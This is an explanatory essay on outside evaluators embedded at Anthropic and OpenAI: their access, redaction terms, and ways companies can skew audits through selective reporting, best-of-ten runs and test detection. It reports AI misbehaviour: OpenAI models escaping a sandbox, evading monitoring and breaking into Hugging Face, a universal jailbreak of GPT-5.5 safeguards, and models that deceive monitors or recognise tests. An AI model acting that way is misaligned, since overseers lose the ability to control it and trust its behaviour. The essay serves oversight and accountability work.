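The release of GPT-5.5 in 2026 showed the drawback. The UK AI Security Institute found it the most capable model it had tested on individual cyberattack tasks. The model could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to release the model to the public anyway and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. In six hours of expert work, the institute found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past those safeguards for all types of dangerous request.

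OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. It may well have been right, and it had further defences, such as banning suspicious accounts. But the institute itself could not properly test the final version. Transformer pointed out that companies also have no obligation to act on what such testers find.

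The institute had the skill to run the test but no right to insist on repeating it. Google had to wait at least 60 days before removing a cookie, which gave the CMA time to object. OpenAI might have needed to wait only a few days for the institute to run a second search, since the first took six hours.

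## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei offered a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. Sam Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same.

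Gyges objects that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR, the evaluator Amodei named. That is a fair criticism of the comparison to bank supervisors, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes part of the terms more bluntly as "police yourselves". According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker than Altman's because a company could keep it by showing an auditor some documents for two weeks.

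### Why the companies made these promises

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test exploited a flaw in their sandbox, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on factors outside the model, such as whether a company's monitors cover every use of its models and how staff respond to worrying behaviour.

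The point about timing is hard to dispute, but it doesn't prove that an evaluator inside OpenAI would have noticed the flaw. The best evidence on that question comes from two short trials described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also helped devise the three access levels discussed earlier. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

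The other trial followed the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They could ask how OpenAI had constructed its datasets, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first was inadequate. But they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Even working on site, the two organisations struggled without the kind of access that let one skilled person find real weaknesses in three weeks.

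### Five conditions for credible evaluation

Evaluators had their own views about what the promises should mean. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set out five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
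2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may remove information only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a time limit.
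4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. This includes protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that will continue after bad news.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They should also be able to talk candidly to relevant staff one to one.

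Several signatories run organisations that would like to be embedded, so they have an interest in generous access. But the conditions would bar those organisations from selling other significant services to the companies they were assessing.

The signatories want such conditions to become standard, and give the forum's AEF-1 as an example. AEF-1 defines minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Evaluators can use it to document the terms of a project, so that readers can judge how much independence and access they had. It can't force a company to offer good terms, but it makes poor ones easier to notice. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to document the pilot's terms this way in the final report.

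### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR's team had started to receive its new access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks.

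Anthropic withholds a few types of information from evaluators, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. It considers architecture usually unimportant for judging risk and especially risky to leak, since evaluators also work with other companies. If architecture does become important, Anthropic can explicitly approve an exception. These exclusions are somewhat wider than those in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which would exempt only customers' and other third parties' data from the access itself.

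The six are also not allowed to share what they learn with the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This restriction became more important in November, when OpenAI announced that METR would assess its models too.

Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. In the lowest, Anthropic decides what information a narrow study needs, and evaluators need its approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can demand redactions in certain categories. METR is in the top tier, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the middle tier. Anthropic eventually wants several evaluators in the top tier, but in October its other partnerships were at earlier stages.

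METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards even if Anthropic dislikes it. Anthropic can require METR to remove only information in categories agreed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, but it has the final say on whether a passage belongs to one of those categories. METR can respond by saying publicly what access it had and whether it thought a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

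Suppose METR found that a monitor had missed a dangerous action, and Anthropic redacted METR's explanation of the failure because it described the monitor's design. METR could still report the failure and say that the redaction made its evidence look weaker than it was. Readers would then have to decide whom to believe. That is better than not knowing about the redaction, but it would be better still to have an independent referee settle the disagreement.

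Anthropic is also discussing whether METR and other nonprofits could pay for some of their embedded work themselves. In the long run, it would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither kind of funding exists yet. For now, it directly pays Accenture, a consultancy it has also engaged as an evaluator.

### What METR could learn from a written report

Five days after the announcement, METR published its review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, working only from the internal version. The reviewers had begun before the new terms applied and had no embedded access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic did neither, and its comments led only to small changes to the wording and to the method of some experiments.

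METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. It doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a higher risk.

One of METR's objections was that the concealment benchmark Anthropic used to estimate whether a model could evade internal monitoring left out important tactics, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Tactics of this kind later appeared in real incidents. Some incidents also involved a type of severe misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which led METR to question that entire argument.

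A reader can find faults like these without access to a company's systems. The internal version helped by giving examples of past worrying behaviour and of how the monitors had responded. After reading them, METR thought that a model was more likely to sabotage safety research, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. It recommended publishing four pieces of the redacted information.

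METR could not tell from the report how often the monitors would fail. Its main recommendations included end-to-end testing of the monitoring system by people trying to get past it, which requires access to that system. METR had already done some of this testing in its three-week trial.

A written review can be more thorough if the company answers questions. The biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report. It received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. SecureBio broadly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review too.

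### What METR learned from internal data

METR's 5 November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows that an evaluator can do much more with internal data. The speedup matters for safety because AI that greatly accelerates AI research might produce dangerous capabilities before anyone is ready for them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff put in around 28 person-weeks, more than nine times as much as in the March trial. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

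METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By this measure, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

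The estimate depended on METR's analytical choices. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

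METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate had exactly doubled, then without AI's contribution it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. METR called its estimate substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

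METR could also compare Anthropic's private and public claims. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had considerably sped up its work, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

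METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate on Anthropic's estimate, but people who read only that version could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence because it contained confidential information that Anthropic said could help other developers progress faster. This concern is serious, particularly for a report about faster progress, because publishing details of a dangerous technique could teach competitors to use it and so increase the risk.

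METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether important findings depended on it. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

The missing evidence might have been less conclusive than readers imagine. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. This uncertainty makes outside scrutiny more valuable, because other experts might have interpreted the same data differently, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter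 as well as access.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one in the October agreement. It isn't clear how much more METR could have published under the newer terms. If Anthropic may remove only passages that reproduce confidential intellectual property, METR might be able to summarise some of the hidden evidence, though Anthropic would still decide which passages qualified.

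The October and November reports together show an awkward trade-off, because a company that shows its evaluators more has more to lose from what they publish. Anthropic redacted nothing from a review based on a written report, but it redacted most of the key evidence from an assessment based on its internal data.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI moved more slowly. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as partners.

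Apollo Research has the broadest assignment, which is to study whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, or about 100 person-weeks if all six are full time. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and flagged behaviour, as well as conversations with researchers. Apollo will publish two reports.

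METR plans two assessments. In one, it will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It will receive a sample of checkpoints, transcripts from training and evaluations, and records from the monitors. METR can decide what to look for within the agreed limits. The other would test OpenAI's monitors, but in November the two sides had only a preliminary agreement on it.

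Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use model internals to monitor and debug training runs. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this sounded a lot like contract work. The work is no less useful for safety as a result, but a team whose main job is to help OpenAI improve its training is more a consultant than an auditor.

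Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted). The pilot will last six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce staff can study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review selected evaluations, many old transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe enough.

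### How the terms compare

Amodei promised continuing access, whereas OpenAI's announced pilots with Apollo and Transluce have end dates. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because models and safeguards change quickly. They would accept periodic reviews only as a temporary measure. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

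OpenAI has stricter rules about talking to staff than Anthropic, which encourages its staff to share information with METR. Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish something just because an employee said it. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo could report this if OpenAI formally confirmed it, or if Apollo could establish it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

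The best-documented arrangements differ less in their financial terms. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. METR's November assessment of Anthropic worked in much the same way.

OpenAI's redaction terms are looser than those in Anthropic's October agreement. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", a phrase that could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Both evaluators can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions.

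The rule on unreleased models is more restrictive. Transluce can test a model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish the results. This is a large omission because the Hugging Face incident involved models in internal testing. If Transluce found that an internal model often deceived its testers and the released models did not, it could publish only the finding about the released models.

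OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, would see both sets of results. It will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted report. Disputes over access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that fails, Transluce can take its concerns to the committee directly. This comes close to the unfiltered contact with the board that the AI Evaluator Forum's letter called for. Charnock and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's evaluators could take serious concerns to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. They also want developers to publish a reply saying which recommendations they will adopt.

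Under the published terms, no one on the committee has to act on Transluce's reports, but the directors couldn't later claim that they hadn't been told.

### Is this employee-like access?

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's pilots fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow assignments, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack messages. She said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

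Transluce partly agrees and says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the choice of partners, also thought OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord and didn't mention the earlier, much stronger pledge. He added that former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable.

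OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

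The reply about standards is true, but the lack of an agreed standard explains only why the companies' terms differ, not why OpenAI chose the narrower ones. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also noted in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic then offered METR much broader access without waiting for standards. The AI Evaluator Forum had also published its conditions two months before OpenAI's announcement, and AEF-1 already existed.

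A narrow assignment can be reasonable for a first attempt, since six weeks on one set of evaluations might produce more than the same time spread across the company. But OpenAI chooses the set, which is a drawback. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI grants most of those requests, the narrow starting point won't matter much.

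Interviews and internal chat are harder to replace. When Anthropic's model searched the company's chat to check a draft safety report, it found relevant observations missing from the draft. An embedded evaluator might find similar omissions at OpenAI, but not if limited to documents and people the company has selected.

### The security case for restrictions

Having evaluators work on site can be safer than giving them remote access. Charnock and colleagues point out that remote evaluations often require a developer to expose information such as login credentials over the internet. An attacker who compromised that access might be able to steal a model's weights, remove its safety controls or insert a backdoor. On site, the developer can provide its own computers, supervise sensitive work and check what leaves the building.

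But embedded evaluators also learn things by accident. They may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or see a design on somebody's screen. Some of this knowledge would be valuable to a competitor.

Embedding evaluators also carries legal risks. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that a security consultant had written for it about a data breach. A frank report by an embedded evaluator could also become evidence, which is a current concern for two companies that recently received demands from the Federal Trade Commission. Only companies that volunteer for scrutiny take this risk.

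Other industries have ways to manage similar problems. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in secured offices inside a bank and have read-only access to relevant systems. In patent cases, experts can read the other side's source code on a secured computer but can't copy it, and every inspection is logged. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. OpenAI's rules for assessors also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

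These precedents mostly limit what inspectors can change or take away, and whom they can work for next. They provide good support for OpenAI's secure workspace and staff vetting, and for checking a report for secrets before publication, but less for a list of approved interviewees. An evaluator cleared to see checkpoints of an unreleased model doesn't obviously become a greater security risk by talking to the engineer who trained it.

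The list does help protect OpenAI from the publication of unguarded remarks that may be wrong or unfair, and it is sensible to require confirmation before publishing them. But Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell on-site reviewers about concerns they have never raised with management. If an employee has to wait for OpenAI to join the conversation, the evaluator may never hear those concerns.

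Full access to Slack is a more difficult case because a company's chat contains trade secrets, personal matters and customers' problems alongside discussions of safety. OpenAI could let assessors use its computers to search the channels about monitoring and evaluations, without copying anything. Charnock and colleagues suggest a useful general rule: a developer should give evaluators any relevant information they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them.

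### Which systems the evaluators can use

The programmes open different parts of the developers' experimentation infrastructure.

| Programme | Evaluation pipeline | Telemetry | A/B tests on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team can use | Internal systems and safeguards, but no customer data | Not listed |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints and evaluation results | Monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Not listed |
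| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, mainly to monitor training | Not listed | Not listed |
| METR at OpenAI | Sampled checkpoints and transcripts from one training run | Monitoring records for that run | Not listed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment evaluations and a handful of models | Transcripts from past training and tests, not from customers' use | Not listed |

All five cover some of what happens before a model's public release, which outside testers have found hardest to observe. They give evaluators access to telemetry mainly from training, testing and internal use. This helps evaluators assess the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, but they will learn much less about what happens to customers.

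None of the programmes lists A/B tests on live users. Another update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter users could therefore pass through OpenAI's release process without giving any of the four assessors a reason to look at the test results. An assessor at OpenAI would have to ask for those results, while METR might be able to see similar ones at Anthropic if the company's own risk team can, since averages for large groups of users need not reveal any customer's data.

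A modest request would be for OpenAI to show an assessor the test plan and every measured outcome for each major update, without sharing any conversations. The assessor could then see whether anyone had measured dependence, distress or sycophancy before the launch.

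## Selective disclosure and gaming

An assessor who asked OpenAI for every measured outcome of an update would have to trust that the list was complete. A company can mislead an auditor without reporting any false figures. It can leave out tests that went badly, repeat a test and report only the best result, recognise the auditor's queries and treat them differently, or stop running tests that might produce bad results. Staff can do some of this without meaning to deceive, and a remedy for one of these practices may not prevent another.

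### Results left out

OpenAI may have withheld information from the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. In a letter to Sam Altman, US senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the investigation's terms and given METR and Redwood Research data on only one week of the agents' activity. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal asks whether OpenAI refused the investigators anything, and his letter contains allegations and questions, not findings.

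OpenAI may have set the limit simply because the investigators had only six days and already had more material than they could read. But one week of data can't show how long the activity lasted. A random sample of hours from the whole period, equal in size, would have answered that question better, but it would have made the agents' conversations harder to follow from start to finish.

A company can also withhold results from its own managers. MLex (2026) reported that jurors in the states' trial against Meta in August 2026 saw a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained about redactions in material for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and other executives. The employees said company lawyers were removing critical teen-safety information to avoid litigation risk. The jury heard that the lawyers had cut statistics showing that Instagram's algorithms sent content about suicide,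 eating disorders and bullying to teenagers at a much higher rate than to adults. Mosseri defended Meta's commitment to transparency. If the employees were right, an auditor who read only what executives read would also have missed the statistics, and would have needed the drafts or the original data to find them.

### The best of ten runs

Suppose a company runs the same evaluation ten times, each time with a fresh but equally valid set of tasks, and the scores follow a normal distribution. If Φ(x) is the chance that one score falls below x, the chance that all ten do is Φ(x)¹⁰. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the highest score, and its average, in standard deviations above the mean, is

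∫ x × 10φ(x)Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

where φ is the density of the normal curve. By symmetry, the lowest of the ten scores lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean.

The earlier example of a dangerous-capability test with 50 tasks and a threshold of 20% shows how this could affect a safety decision. Suppose the model can actually solve 25% of such tasks, so it should fail. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.25 × 0.75/50), or about 6 percentage points. The model passes if the company can report a score below 20%.

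| Number of runs | Average distance of the lowest score below the mean | Average lowest score | Chance that at least one run passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 22% | 30% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 18% | 59% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16% | 83% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 14% | 97% |

This can happen without anyone cheating. An engineer who gets a worrying score will probably check the grader for bugs, find one and rerun the test, but is less likely to check after a reassuring score. Each correction may be justified, but the company still stops checking once it gets a result it likes.

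An auditor who reruns the test many times will learn that the true figure is about 25%, but will struggle to prove that the company picked its score, because about one honest run in sixteen would come out at least 1.54 standard deviations too low. Rerunning several different evaluations can provide stronger evidence. If the company had published the best of ten runs for each of four evaluations, its scores would on average be 1.54 standard deviations too favourable. Averaging four scores halves the standard deviation, so the gap would be about 3.1 standard errors, which would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand audits.

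Choosing the most extreme score is sometimes right. A company that tries ten scaffolds in a test of cyberattack skills should report the one that worked best, because an attacker would look for it too. The auditor therefore needs to know how many versions the company tried and whether it chose the highest or the lowest score.

### One answer for the auditor

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car running on rollers. Software in the car used signals such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position to recognise the test, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which accused the company in September 2015. More laboratory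 tests of the same kind would not have revealed the difference. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed it by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

A less clear-cut case involves Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on its platforms. According to internal documents described in a Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), Meta learned that Japanese regulators were searching the library to judge how well the company controlled scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most in the library, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". By the end, staff were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements a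 week, and none in the last four days. Meta added the method to a playbook for use in other countries.

Meta replied that this was not misleading, because it had removed the scams from its platforms and not just from the library. This differs from the Volkswagen case, since the clean-up probably protected some people. But the searches were useful to regulators only as a sample of all the advertisements on the platforms. Once Meta had started by removing scams that appeared in the searches regulators were most likely to run, the results made the rest of the platform look better than it was. A developer that trained its model to refuse an auditor's favourite prompts would likewise make the rest of the model's behaviour look better than it was.

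### When a manipulated audit is undetectable

Computer scientists call it fairwashing when a company makes a discriminatory system look fair, for example by changing its answers to an auditor. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that under some conditions an auditor cannot detect this at all. They assume that:

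- the auditor can only send queries through an interface the company runs
- the company can tell that these queries come from the auditor
- the company knows what the auditor will measure
- there is some set of answers that would pass

A company whose real system would fail can then send the passing answers instead. More queries don't help, because the company controls all of the auditor's evidence. The second assumption matters most in practice. It always holds when the auditor uses a dedicated audit interface, but an auditor who uses ordinary customer accounts may be able to avoid it.

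In a simulation, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues built a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. It gave women a positive prediction only 24% as often as men, far below the 80% the auditor required. The simulated company could pass by changing about a third of women's negative answers to positive. The researchers then let the auditor compare some of the company's answers with those on the public interface, where the auditor had to guess each person's gender from their first name and was right 94% of the time. With 127 comparisons in a total of 750 queries, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time. About 340 comparisons were enough to detect it almost every time, so the second source can be quite imprecise.

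The estimate of how often the two sources disagree by accident has to be independent of the company. If the company supplies it, it can choose a figure high enough to explain away the manipulation. An auditor should be similarly wary of an AI developer's own estimate of its safety classifier's errors.

Keeping test questions secret also helps. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, show that an auditor can use a private set of correct answers to detect suspicious responses. If the company knows that set, it can always find answers that look both fair and honest. The paper mentions Meta's emergency feed changes as a real case of a system that differed during an audit, but nobody has shown that Meta made the changes to mislead the researchers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) discusses cryptography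 and secure hardware as ways to protect both the evaluator's and the developer's secrets.

A company could also answer the auditor honestly and change the model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that must keep its answers to questions the auditor has already asked but can change all its other answers. The paper proves that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions protects the auditor better than picking them at random, because the auditor can't infer from one answer how the company might change the others. The proof covers models that give yes-or-no answers, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy. Still, large language models are very flexible, so an auditor who can't check which model is in use shouldn't expect clever questions to make up for it. Hardware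 attestation might make the check possible.

An auditor can send the same prompts through the audit interface and through ordinary paid accounts, which is the most direct equivalent of driving the car on the road. Suppose the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests from the auditor but only 95% from customers. By the sample-size formula given earlier, sending about 290 prompts through each route would have an 80% chance of revealing the difference. The test is cheap enough to repeat every month, but it won't work for a model that only the developer's staff can use.

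It also may not catch a model with evaluation awareness, which might recognise that a prompt looks like a test through either route. A language model could behave differently under test even if nobody at the company wanted it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected laboratory tests.

### Tests that nobody runs

A company can avoid having to disclose or hide unfavourable findings by not doing the research that would produce them. In September 2021, one day after The Wall Street Journal published Meta's own findings about Instagram and teenage girls, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to senior executives about whether to "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues", according to *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* quotes him saying that Apple "doesn't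 seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had worked surprisingly well. Executives discussed centralising sensitive research, outsourcing it or disbanding some teams, and favoured centralising it, according to Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta's Social-Issue Research*.

Zuckerberg's worry about the consequences of such research proved well founded. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who said she became hooked on Meta's and YouTube's services as a child. The day before, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In August, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for at least $12 billion, while denying wrongdoing. The states' claims relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google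 Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* warns company lawyers that every internal debate over such features is now potential evidence, and that AI companies may find it harder than social networks to blame content on their users.

*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025), a former Meta researcher's written answers to a Senate committee, gives the most detailed account of how Meta treated research after the leak. Sattizahn, one of six whistleblowers, worked mostly on virtual reality. He says that lawyers blocked some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, made researchers redesign others to collect less incriminating information, and edited the results of nearly every report he published after the leak. He believes the purpose was to let Meta deny knowing about the harm.

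Meta disputes this. It says that lawyers never edit results, that it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, and that it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn answers that the whistleblowers did some of those studies themselves, under the restrictions he describes. He is right that the number of studies is little evidence of which questions researchers could ask, but it is evidence against any claim that Meta stopped doing safety research.

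Another much-cited case, Project Mercury, began before the leak. According to a court filing described by Carrier Management (2025), Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 to study what happened when people gave up Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, and Meta called off further work. Meta replied that the method was flawed, according to ThePrint's *US filings allege Meta shut down internal research* (2025). Meta spokesman Andy Stone, quoted by LegalReader, said the pilot had tried and failed to overcome "expectation effects", meaning that people who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better without it because they expect to.

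That is a sensible scientific objection, since people who give up Facebook know they have done so. It would have been a better reason to stop if Meta had then run a study that avoided the problem, such as a long holdout in which some users got a gentler feed without being told. That study would have raised the same ethical issues as Facebook's 2012 experiment on emotions, so the choice wasn't easy.

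Other evidence points the same way. *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told a Tennessee jury that Meta had restricted the findings of a large study of young Instagram users. According to TechDefused, Brian Boland, a former executive who testified in both March trials, said that research teams had once worked with relative freedom but apparently no longer did. Most of these accounts come from opponents in court or from critics who left the company. The documents show fairly clearly that Meta's leaders saw research as a risk, and there is reasonable evidence that lawyers narrowed some of it. How much research Meta would otherwise have done is unknown.

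### Would a duty to disclose discourage testing?

For some tests it probably would. Suppose a test is worth B to the company, has a probability p of giving a bad result, and would cost the company C if outsiders learned of that result, which happens with probability q. A company that cares only about its own interests will run the test if

B > p × q × C

A duty to disclose raises q, the chance that outsiders learn of a bad result, to 1. If they would otherwise have learned of one bad result in ten, the test must now benefit the developer ten times as much to justify running it. Developers will still run capability evaluations and most A/B tests, because they can't improve their products without them. They could more easily stop measuring how dependent users become on a chatbot.

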